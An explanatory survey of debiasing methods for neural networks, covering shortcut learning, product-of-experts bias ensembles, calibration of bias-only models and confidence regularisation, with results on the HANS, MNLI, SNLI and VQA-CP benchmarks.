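# Explicit and implicit debiasing of neural networks: when subtracting a known bias lowers accuracy on out-of-distribution tests

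## Shortcuts in training data and two ways of removing them

In visual question answering, a neural network answers questions about photographs. It can often answer "What colour is the rose?" correctly without using the photograph, by guessing "red", because most roses in the training data are red. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* and note that a rose of a rarer colour, such as blue, requires more than guessing. Several training methods take a known regularity like this and subtract its influence while the network learns. The resulting network can be less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, even on tests that researchers built to reward the subtraction.

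This kind of guessing has been possible since *VQA* (2015) introduced the task. The paper gives "What color is the banana?" as a question that a model can answer from the wording alone. The paper's image-only model, which never received the question, scored 28.13% on open-ended questions, lower than always answering "yes".

Newer models can still answer many visual questions without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) gave language models only the text of questions from established vision benchmarks. They correctly answered 66.7% of the questions in AI2D, which covers diagrams, and 51.2% in MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. The paper attributes this to wording that gives the answer away and to facts the models already knew. Scores depend heavily on the questions, though. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which controls how each question is phrased, six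 open models scored only about 1% to 9% without the image. Some cues may also have gone unnoticed. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did better when the image was left out without comment than when the model was told it was missing and asked to guess.

### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses "shortcut" for a decision rule that scores well on ordinary benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Such a rule relies on a bias, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task, so it may not predict the label elsewhere. "Bias" need not imply prejudice here, although gender is the feature in some of the standard experiments.

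In one toy example, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the object. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape, as people assume, rather than position. In a less artificial case, a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the picture, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It worked well on scans from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

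An in-distribution test cannot show whether a model relies on a bias. The test and training examples come from the same distribution, usually because one dataset was split at random, so the bias is as useful in the test as it was in training. An out-of-distribution test weakens, removes or reverses the link between bias and label. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) add in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the change should concern features irrelevant to the task, such as the background in a test of object recognition.

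*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) argues that a network picks up a bias in its training data only when the bias is easier to learn than the task. The experiment used small photographs of objects, distorted so that the type of distortion corresponded to the type of object in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the object scored 22.72% on a test without that link, compared with 80.00% for a network trained on data without the link. When the task was to name the distortion and the object served as the bias, the scores were 98.34% and 99.62%.

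### Reversed in the test, absent from the test, or weak in training

The term "out-of-distribution" leaves open how the link has changed, and the difference matters a good deal for what a high score means.

A test can reverse the bias in the training data, as VQA-CP, a widely used benchmark for visual question answering, roughly does. "Tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport..." questions in its training set and "skiing" in its test set, and Teney and colleagues found that the answer frequencies in the two sets are approximately inverse to each other. A test can also effectively remove the bias by making it uninformative. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) put an artificial token in front of sentences. The token matched the correct label 80% of the time in training but was chosen at random for the test, so it no longer systematically helped or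 misled the model.

Suppose that 90% of some type of yes/no question have the answer "yes" in training. A network that has learned to answer "no" regardless of the image scores 90% on a test that reverses these frequencies, 50% on one where the answers are evenly split, and 10% on an in-distribution test. Teney and colleagues tried a similar method on VQA-CP, using a program that ignores the image and draws its answer at random from the inverted training frequencies. It got 83.25% of yes/no questions right, more than any of the published methods they compared it with. A gain on a reversed test may therefore come from better use of the image or from learning the bias backwards, and the score alone doesn't show which. Learning the bias backwards doesn't help on a test where the bias has been removed.

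Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, expected debiasing to bring no gain if most training examples are free of the bias, because a network trained on them is not biased. They also expected no gain if the new test set contains the same bias as the training data, which can occur even when the two come from quite different sources.

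Debiasing can do slight harm when the training data has no bias. In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023), a method that searches for examples that conflict with the bias lost a little accuracy on such data. It had identified and emphasised examples that were merely difficult.

### Two families of methods

Explicit bias ensembles require the researcher to have a particular bias in mind. In the version by Clark and colleagues, the researcher first trains a bias-only model, a simple predictor that receives only the suspect feature as input. For visual questions, that input is the type of question without the image, so the model can learn only the usual answers to each type. The researcher then trains the main model, which is the one they want to keep. For each training example, the procedure combines the two models' predictions, measures the error of the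 combined prediction, and adjusts only the main model to reduce it. The simplest way to combine the predictions is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results.

Suppose the answer to one type of question is nearly always "red". When the photograph shows a red rose, the bias-only model alone brings the merged prediction close to the right answer. The error is small, so training does little to teach the main model the shortcut. When the rose is blue, the merged prediction is badly wrong, and the main model has to make the whole correction. At test time, the researcher runs the main model without the bias-only model.

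A picture of a red rose fits the shortcut that roses are red, but it also helps a model learn what red looks like. According to *Mind the Trade-off* (2020), debiasing methods for language tasks improve out-of-distribution scores by weakening the training signal from part of the data, which lowers in-distribution accuracy. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger form of this problem, called bias over-estimation. If the biased model predicts a large share of the examples correctly and with high confidence, those examples effectively drop out of the main model's training, and the main model may never learn some labels properly.

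Implicit methods don't require anyone to identify the bias beforehand. They use signals from training itself, and many use the order in which the network learns examples. An example is bias-aligned if the bias points to its correct label (a red rose, when the bias is colour) and bias-conflicting if it points to a wrong one (a blue rose). Nam and colleagues observed that when a network learns a bias, it fits the bias-aligned examples early and the bias-conflicting ones later. An example that stays difficult while others become easy is therefore probably bias-conflicting, so the method gives it more weight.

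Other implicit methods leave the example weights unchanged and regularise the network by adding a penalty that discourages certain solutions. Spectral decoupling, for example, penalises outputs that are far from a set value. This is meant to keep the network learning other features even when one is statistically dominant.

Clark and colleagues point out that reweighting requires at least a small number of training examples free of the bias. If every rose in the training data is red, for example, reweighting cannot add a blue one. This limit applies whether or not the bias has been identified.

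Both families are still in use. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a paper on how vision models pick up traces of image metadata, surveys earlier work on reweighting, parallel models that capture the shortcut, ensembles of biased models and altered training objectives.

### What "explicit" and "implicit" refer to

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" debiasing cause confusion because "explicit" could mean that the method contains an explicit model of the bias or that someone has stated what the bias is. Most authors who use both terms mean the second.

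In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) call a method explicit if it has access to labels for the bias during training. This definition includes group upweighting, which has no second model. Group upweighting sorts the training examples into groups by label and bias (red roses, blue roses, red violets and so on) and weights each example in inverse proportion to its group's size. Only one of the five explicit methods they compare is a bias ensemble, so the paper's results about "explicit methods" are mostly about techniques other than ensembles.

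Other papers use "explicit" and "implicit" in much the same way. *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023) uses "explicit" only for methods that require knowing the bias variables and which examples are bias-aligned. In *ShortcutProbe* (2025), group labels make the unwanted correlation explicit. Han and colleagues classify methods by whether the bias is known, and put ensembles and group-based training in the same category.

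The number of models a method uses does not determine whether it is explicit or implicit. The method of Nam and colleagues is implicit even though it trains two networks side by side, one of them deliberately biased, because the biased network learns the easy pattern unaided. Clark and colleagues' reweighting baseline is explicit, although its bias-only model is used only to supply weights and is never part of an ensemble. Han and colleagues' method can be explicit, with biased models built from prior knowledge, or implicit, with a biased copy of the network when there is no such knowledge.

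A debiasing method is explicit if the researcher has to specify the bias, and implicit otherwise. The researcher can specify it by labeling each example or by using a bias-only model restricted to the suspect feature, which needs no extra labels. Explicit bias ensembles are therefore one of several kinds of explicit method. The distinction between explicit and implicit methods is less clear in practice, because information about the bias can enter through tuning. Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings of every method, including the implicit ones, by accuracy on a validation set with all groups weighted equally, which cannot be computed without knowing the groups.

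### What average accuracy leaves out

The baseline in all these comparisons is standard training, which minimises the average loss over the training examples without any debiasing. A network can keep that average low by relying on a shortcut that works for most examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. The network averaged 97.3% accuracy on the in-distribution test but 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to classify hair colour and the bias was gender, the accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, or under 1%. If a test set has the same proportions, a network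 can misclassify every blond man and lose less than a point of average accuracy. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since both networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples even in their worst group.

Per-group accuracy measures each combination of label and bias separately. Some researchers then report accuracy on the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues do, and others report the mean over groups, weighted equally, as Shrestha and colleagues do. However, a method can raise this mean by gaining on a rare group while losing on common ones. Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on bias-conflicting examples alone. This shows whether a network still follows the bias, but a network that has learned to predict the opposite of the bias can also score well on these examples.

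Visual questions have too many groups for this to be practical, so Kervadec and colleagues split the answers by frequency instead. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, groups questions of the same kind about the same thing, such as the colour of roses, and keeps only the groups in which some answers are much more common than others. An answer belongs to the tail if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group, and otherwise to the head. The same answer can therefore fall on different sides in different groups: "red" is a head answer for roses and a tail answer for violets. Head accuracy and tail accuracy are a model's accuracy on questions with head answers and tail answers, respectively.

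To check that the tail score detects bias, they trained the same type of network on two versions of the data, one with the questions balanced to reduce bias and one left raw. Overall accuracy was similar, at 60.7% with the balanced data and 59.8% with the raw data, but accuracy on the rarest answers fell by about a quarter, from 24.6% to 18.3%. A debiasing method that works as intended should raise the tail score, though it may lower the head score. If both scores fall, the network has lost something besides the bias.

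## Natural language inference: dividing out a known bias

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither ("neutral"). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". In 2019, three groups of researchers each turned the product of experts into a debiasing method and tested it on this task.

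### Two shortcuts in the sentence pairs

Most of the experiments train on MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres, or on SNLI, an older collection of 549,367 pairs based on image captions. For each premise in both datasets, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, point out that workers often saved time by negating the premise to get a contradiction. Words such as "not" therefore predict the contradiction label.

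Because of such habits, a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. This is called the hypothesis-only bias. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) report in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* that such classifiers have reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, about twice the 34% that comes from always giving the most common label. He and colleagues trained one that reached 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. Researchers test whether a full model depends on this bias by using "hard" subsets of the test data, which keep only the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. On these subsets the hypothesis suggests a wrong label by construction, so a model that learned to avoid the suggested label would also score higher.

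The other bias is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This assumption gives the right answer for the judge and the actor above, but the wrong one if the two swap places in the premise. Training on MNLI does little to correct it, because it holds for 2,158 of the relevant training pairs and fails for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a network can handle these pairs with a separate rule about negation.

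McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS, using templates to generate 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In a third of the pairs, the hypothesis arranges those words in any order (lexical overlap). In another third, it is an unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence), and in the rest it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent). Half of each third are entailments and half are not, so always answering "entailment" scores 50%. Word overlap is therefore uninformative across HANS as a whole and misleading on the non-entailment half.

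Four models trained on MNLI almost always answered "entailment". They scored nearly perfectly on the half of the test where that was correct and mostly below 10% on the other half. One of them was BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, although earlier tests had suggested that it could distinguish the two. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure largely to the training data rather than to the network's capacity.

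### Why multiplying in training divides the bias out

Clark and colleagues justify the product of experts with a probabilistic argument. They split the sentence pair X into the bias B (the amount of word overlap, for example) and the signal S, which is everything else. They assume that B and S are independent given the label Y, so among pairs with the same label, the overlap carries no information about the signal.

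By Bayes' rule, P(Y|B,S) is proportional to P(Y|S) × P(B|Y,S). Under the assumption, P(B|Y,S) is simply P(B|Y), and a second use of Bayes' rule turns this into P(Y|B) × P(B) / P(Y). P(B) is the same for every label, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves

P(Y|X) ∝ P(Y|B) × P(Y|S) / P(Y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the labels are equally common, as they roughly are in MNLI, P(Y) drops out as well.

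The researcher wants P(Y|S), the prediction from the signal alone. It is usually impossible to train for this directly, because nobody can produce a version of the sentences without the bias. In a product of experts, however, training moves the combined prediction towards P(Y|X). Write p_b for the bias-only model's probabilities and p_m for the main model's. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best main model is

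p_m ∝ P(Y|X) / p_b

If p_b equals P(Y|B), the remaining factor is P(Y|S). Multiplying by the bias-only model's probabilities during training therefore divides them out of the network that the researcher keeps. He et al. arrived at an equivalent method by adding the two models' raw scores, so that the main model learns what the biased one doesn't explain. Adding scores before converting them to probabilities has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

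In standard training, the gradient from each example raises the network's score for the right label in proportion to one minus the probability the network already gives that label. A product of experts uses the combined probability instead. Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each 0.50. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.90, the combined probability is also 0.90, so the increase is proportional to 0.10, a fifth of what it would be in standard training. If the bias-only model gives the right label only 0.10, the increase is proportional to 0.90. An example has no effect on the main model if the bias-only model gets it right with certainty, and has the same effect as in standard training if the bias-only model is evenly split.

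Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the two models together instead of one after the other, and block the bias-only model's errors from changing any layers that the two share. They also propose a second method, debiased focal loss, which weights each example directly. The loss for one example is

−(1 − b)^γ × log m

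where b and m are the probabilities that the bias-only and main models give to the right label, and γ controls how steeply the weight falls. At their default of γ = 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if b is 0.90 and 0.81 if b is 0.10. Setting γ to 1 gives the reweighting baseline of Clark and colleagues. In the case of two labels, a network that minimised this loss exactly would divide by the bias-only model once at γ = 1 and twice at γ = 2, so the default can subtract more than the bias contributes.

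### A worked example

Suppose entailment and non-entailment are equally common labels. For one sentence pair, the signal favours entailment by odds of 8 to 3, and the word overlap favours it by 3 to 2. If the signal and the overlap are independent given the label, the odds multiply to 24 to 6, or 4 to 1, so the probability of entailment under P(Y|X) is 0.80. A network trained in the standard way would learn to predict this probability.

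A bias-only model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so a label to which it gives a probability of 0.60 is correct 60% of the time. Here, a calibrated bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.60, or odds of 3 to 2. Dividing odds of 4 to 1 by these odds leaves 8 to 3, so the main model gives entailment 0.73, exactly what the signal supports. An overconfident bias-only model might give entailment 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by those odds leaves 4 to 9, so the main model gives entailment only 0.31 and predicts non-entailment, although the signal and the bias both favour entailment.

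If word overlap has no connection with the label in the training data, the signal alone sets P(Y|X) at 0.73. Dividing by a bias-only prediction of 0.50 changes nothing, but dividing by 0.90 leaves odds of 8 to 27, a probability of 0.23, and the main model again picks the wrong label. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore cause errors even when there is no bias to remove.

### Gains on HANS, costs on MNLI

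In the first experiments, debiasing raised accuracy on HANS by about three to seven percentage points and lowered it on MNLI by up to about two points. Each bias-only model used a handful of features that measured how much the two sentences' words overlapped.

| Study | Main model | Method | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Recurrent network | Product of experts | 78.73 → 76.63 | 50.58 → 53.69 |
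| Clark and colleagues | BERT | Product of experts | 84.24 → 82.97 | 62.40 → 67.92 |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | Reweighting | 84.24 → 83.54 | 62.40 → 69.19 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | Product of experts | 84.51 → 84.19 | 61.88 → 66.31 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | BERT | Debiased focal loss | 84.51 → 83.95 | 61.88 → 69.26 |

The HANS averages combine two large changes in opposite directions. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 26.4% to 71.2% on non-entailment pairs and lowered it from 98.4% to 64.7% on entailment pairs. Some fall was likely because the standard network had been right on entailment pairs largely by answering "entailment" almost every time.

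On the lexical-overlap third of HANS, however, debiasing lowered accuracy on entailments from 96.30% to 53.67% and raised accuracy on non-entailments from 49.03% to 81.34%. The average of the two fell from 72.7% to 67.5%, so debiasing did worse than standard training on this part of an out-of-distribution test. The debiased network answered "non-entailment" on about 64% of these examples. That could mean that it had learned to treat overlap as a sign of non-entailment, or just that it was unsure. Contradiction and neutral both count as non-entailment on HANS, so guessing at random among the three labels would produce that answer two-thirds of the time.

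He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. With overlap features in the biased model, BERT's F1 on non-entailments rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for lexical overlap and from 0.4 to 41.2 for subsequences. These gains can't all come from dividing out word overlap, because a hypothesis-only biased model, which has no access to overlap, raised the lexical-overlap figure further, to 79.8. The debiased BERT models trained for eight passes through the data and the standard one for four, which may account for part of the gains. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues debiased BERT against the hypothesis-only bias, its HANS accuracy went from 61.88% to 60.43%, a change smaller than the spread between runs.

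The methods worked better when they targeted the same bias as the test. On the hard subset of SNLI, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 80.53% to 82.15%, but lowered it by 0.4 points on the ordinary test. InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder, gained 4.8 points on the hard subset but lost 3.9 on the ordinary test. Debiased focal loss lowered InferSent's accuracy on the ordinary test from 84.24% to 73.54%. Training one BERT model against both biases at once raised accuracy by 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 points on MNLI's hard subset.

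### Giving up a valid cue and subtracting too much

Part of the loss in in-distribution accuracy is unavoidable, because the debiased network ignores a cue that still predicts the label there. Suppose that the signal favours non-entailment by 3 to 2, while the overlap favours entailment by 3 to 1. Standard training combines them into odds of 2 to 1 for entailment, so in test data with the same bias, the network's answer is right two times out of three. Dividing by a perfectly calibrated bias-only model leaves odds of 3 to 2 for non-entailment, an answer that is right only one time in three in the same data. In test data without the bias, the debiased network is right three times out of five, and the standard network two times out of five.

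Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on other inference datasets. The product of experts improved accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 points on the two MNLI test sets, whose biases are very similar to SNLI's. The researchers chose the strength of the debiasing separately for each dataset, using labelled examples from it, so the gains don't show how the method would perform on an unseen dataset.

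Subtracting too much of the bias lowers accuracy in a different way. In the worked example, the main model that gives entailment 0.31 is usually wrong whether or not the bias holds in the test data, so its out-of-distribution accuracy falls too.

He et al. tried an extreme form of subtraction by deleting every training example that the biased model got right and training on the rest. The bias always points to a wrong label in the remaining examples. When the biased model treated sentences as unordered collections of words, the SNLI accuracy of ESIM, a recurrent network, fell from 88.0% to 22.2%. This is well below the roughly 33% expected from random guessing, because ESIM had learned the reverse of the bias.

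In *Mind the Trade-off*, multiplying the bias-only model back in at test time restored MNLI accuracy to the level of standard training, and also brought back the poor HANS accuracy. This shows that the subtraction caused the loss of MNLI accuracy, but not whether it went too far. An ideal main model is P(Y|X) divided by p_b, so multiplying by p_b recovers P(Y|X) even if p_b was badly overconfident. Testing whether the subtraction went too far requires changing how much the bias-only model subtracts and measuring accuracy on both MNLI and HANS.

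### Calibration of the bias-only model

Xiong, Chen and colleagues made this change in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (2021). They first proved two theorems about how a miscalibrated bias-only model affects the best possible main model. Both theorems assume that there are two equally common labels and that bias and signal are independent given the label.

The first theorem shows that once calibration error exceeds a certain threshold, debiasing performance declines as the error grows. Both quantities are defined for a group of examples to which the bias-only model gives the same probability for a label, say 0.90. Calibration error is the difference between 0.90 and the fraction of the group that has the label. Debiasing performance is the share of the group on which the main model picks the label favoured by the signal alone.

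The threshold depends on how much the true strength of the bias varies within the group and on how decisive the signal is. If the signal's odds for entailment in the worked example had been 30 to 1 instead of 8 to 3, the odds for P(Y|X) would have been 45 to 1. Dividing by the overconfident 9 to 1 would have left 5 to 1, which still gives the right label. Calibration therefore matters most where even careful readers would be unsure of the answer, as is often the case in language inference.

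The second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. The main model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that answer a higher probability than P(Y|X) does. In the worked example, P(Y|X) is 0.80, so a bias-only model at 0.60 leaves the answer unchanged and one at 0.90 reverses it. Some reversals are intended, as when the bias had outweighed the signal. But an overconfident bias-only model also causes unjustified reversals, and correcting its confidence can raise accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests.

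Xiong and colleagues then measured the calibration of the usual bias-only models. They grouped predictions by probability, compared each group's average probability with the observed frequency, and averaged the gaps over the labels. The error was 9.83 percentage points for the overlap model on MNLI, 3.01 for the hypothesis-only model, and 7.11 for a model of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a claim's wording often predicts the verdict. The overlap model was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

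Their repair adds a step between training the bias-only model and using it. One version, temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw scores by a single fitted number, which changes its confidence but never its choice of label. It reduced the overlap model's error to 7.70. The other, Dirichlet calibration, fits a more flexible transformation and reduced the error to 4.47. The main model was BERT, and the figures are averages over five runs:

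| Training | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 68.1 |
| With temperature scaling | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Accuracy rose on both MNLI and HANS, which suggests that the uncalibrated model had been subtracting too much. If the original loss on MNLI had come only from giving up a valid cue, subtracting less should have raised accuracy on MNLI and lowered it on HANS. The HANS evidence is weaker, because scores there varied by about three points between runs. The Dirichlet result may also have a second cause. That method raised the overlap model's own accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so the main model was trained against a more accurate estimate of the bias as well as a better calibrated one. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it leaves the overlap model's accuracy unchanged,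 and it recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost on MNLI.

Other results also fit the theory. When Xiong and colleagues set the temperature by hand, MNLI accuracy rose as the overlap model became less confident. Calibrating the underconfident hypothesis-only model made it more confident, and MNLI accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.9% with temperature scaling. On a version of FEVER balanced so that the claim alone does not predict the label, accuracy rose from 62.0% without calibration to 63.3% with temperature scaling and 65.9% with the Dirichlet method. Calibration made no consistent difference in image classification. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bird, so the signal in the image is strong enough to withstand the bias model's miscalibration.

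### When bias and signal are not independent

Good calibration is not enough if the independence assumption fails. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding artificial tokens to MNLI. In 80% of the training pairs, the hypothesis began with a token that matched the label nine times out of ten and ended with "0". In the other 20%, it began with a random token and ended with "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, while the main model received the whole sentence.

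The first token matches the label in about 79% of pairs overall, so a bias-only model that gives the label indicated by the token this probability is calibrated on average. But on pairs with the "1" marker, the token carries no information about the label, and the bias-only model still relies on it. The main model, which had the marker in its input, learned to offset the bias-only model's contribution on these pairs by lowering the probability of the indicated label. It still did so at test time, when the bias-only model was removed, and gave that label an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%.

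Even so, the product of experts beat standard training on the out-of-distribution test, with 71.85% accuracy against 63.23%. Training without the artificial bias gave 78.86%. In a simpler version, where the token's reliability didn't depend on anything else in the sentence, the product of experts came closer to the accuracy of training without the bias, at 76.27% against 78.94%. Learned-Mixin, a variant that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, reached 75.75% on the harder version.

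The bias and the signal are rarely so easy to separate in real sentences. The words in a pair are a shortcut if a model ignores their order, but they also carry much of the meaning. He et al. used an unordered-words classifier as the biased model, and it reached 81.2% on SNLI by itself. Dividing it out lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 90.8% to 84.7%. A decomposable attention model, which matches words between the sentences without regard to order, fell from 85.3% to 62.6% because the biased model already captured most of what the attention model could learn.

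This second model also lost accuracy out of distribution. One stress test adds irrelevant phrases such as "true is true" to the sentences, which lowers the rate of word overlap. After debiasing, the F1 score of the decomposable attention model fell from 46.7 to 35.2 for entailment, from 60.5 to 41.7 for contradiction and from 57.8 to 43.8 for neutral. He and colleagues suggest that the subtraction discarded useful information and that the model had too little capacity to learn anything else.

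Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, varied the bias-only model while keeping BERT as the main model. They tested it on MNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. BERT scored 28.6% on these pairs with standard training, 38.9% with a logistic regression as the bias-only model, and 45.3% with a very small BERT as the bias-only model. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell from 83.8% with standard training to 83.5% with the logistic regression and 80.0% with the small BERT. The test pairs all conflict with the bias, so some of the gain could come from learning the reverse of the bias. Zhao and colleagues also found that overconfident bias-only models can lower in-distribution accuracy, and that subtracting a bias about negation words sometimes lowered scores on HANS,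 where that bias doesn't occur.

### Confidence regularisation

*Mind the Trade-off* proposes confidence regularisation as a way to avoid the loss of in-distribution accuracy. The method trains the network to make less confident predictions on biased examples, rather than reducing what it learns from them.

The method first trains a "teacher", a network of the same design as the main model, in the standard way. For each training example, the weight β is the probability that a bias-only model assigns to the correct label. The method raises each of the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to sum to one. This leaves the teacher's prediction unchanged when β is 0 and moves it towards an even split across the labels as β approaches 1. The main model then trains on these softened probabilities instead of the original labels.

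In the worked example, the teacher gives entailment a probability of 0.80. If entailment is the correct label and the bias-only model gives it 0.60, the new target is about 0.64. If the bias-only model is overconfident and gives it 0.90, the target is about 0.53. Entailment keeps the highest probability in both cases, because raising probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 brings them closer together without changing their order. A product of experts with the same overconfident model would have reversed the answer.

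Over five runs, confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its MNLI accuracy at 84.3%. In the same experiments, the product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.6 points. Part of confidence regularisation's gain did not depend on knowledge of the bias, since training on the teacher's unmodified probabilities, without a bias-only model, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

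Confidence regularisation helped less when the bias was very strong. Quora Question Pairs is a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of its training examples. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of cases, compared with 12% on MNLI, so many of the softened targets were close to an even split and provided little training signal. On PAWS, a challenge set of questions with nearly the same words, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but reduced accuracy on true duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation reduced it to 91.0%. Both methods also lowered accuracy on duplicates in the original data.

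Han and colleagues' method for the same problem introduces the debiasing gradually over the course of training.

### A 2026 study of SNLI

The method is still in use on this task. In April 2026, Mathew applied it to SNLI under the name product-of-experts training, in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*. The main model was ELECTRA-small, a pretrained network with 14 million parameters, and the bias-only model was the same network with only the hypothesis as input. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, and the share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.00%.

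The method weights each example by 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to any label. Despite its name, it doesn't multiply the two models' predictions. The weight doesn't depend on which label is correct, so examples that the hypothesis-only model gets confidently wrong lose as much weight as those it gets confidently right, even though the former are the most useful for unlearning the bias. For the same reason, the weighting doesn't change the ideal prediction for any sentence pair. It changes only which pairs count most in training, so one would expect small effects.

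The fall in agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, because a perfect network would agree with that model exactly as often as the model was right. The paper gives this accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Only the lower figure is compatible with the reported agreement, because a model that is right 57.7% of the time must agree with one that is right 89.1% of the time on at least 46.8% of the examples. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased network agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect network would.

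Mathew also tested 150 SNLI pairs that combine negation with high word overlap. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The study did not test on HANS or on SNLI's hard subset, and it compared debiasing strengths by simulation rather than by training runs.

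## Visual question answering with reversed answer frequencies (VQA-CP v2)

Explicit bias ensembles have made some of their largest gains on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark for visual question answering. The best of the three methods described below raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points, compared with three to seven points in the first experiments on HANS. However, because the test set roughly reverses the answer frequencies of the training set, some of this gain may come from favoring answers that were rare in training.

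### Splitting the questions by type and answer

The questions come from VQA v2, a dataset that pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. This weakens the link between question and answer but doesn't remove it. Without using the image, a program that gives each type of question its most common training answer still scores 32.06%, and a network given only the question scores 43.01%. These scores are possible because the answer frequencies are similar in training and validation.

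Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) report these figures in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They built VQA-CP ("changing priors") so that such guesses would fail. They pooled the training and validation questions and grouped them by question type and answer. There are 65 question types, each defined by the first few words of the question, such as "What color is the". All "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" form one group, whether they ask about a dog or a plate.

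The procedure then assigns whole groups to the training set or the test set, until the test set has about a third of the data. It chooses training groups that cover the test set's vocabulary, so 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training set. VQA-CP v2, the version made from VQA v2, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

Because each group stays whole, an answer that appears with a question type in training should never appear with that type in the test. This can completely reverse the answers to yes/no questions. If the "yes" group for a question type goes to training and the "no" group goes to the test, "yes" is nearly always right for that type in training and nearly always wrong in the test.

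The program that gives the most common training answer scores 8.76% on VQA-CP v2, and would score zero if annotators never disagreed. The question-only network falls to 15.95%. Networks that use the image also lose much of their accuracy. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 59.71% when trained and tested on VQA v2, but 36.33% on VQA-CP v2.

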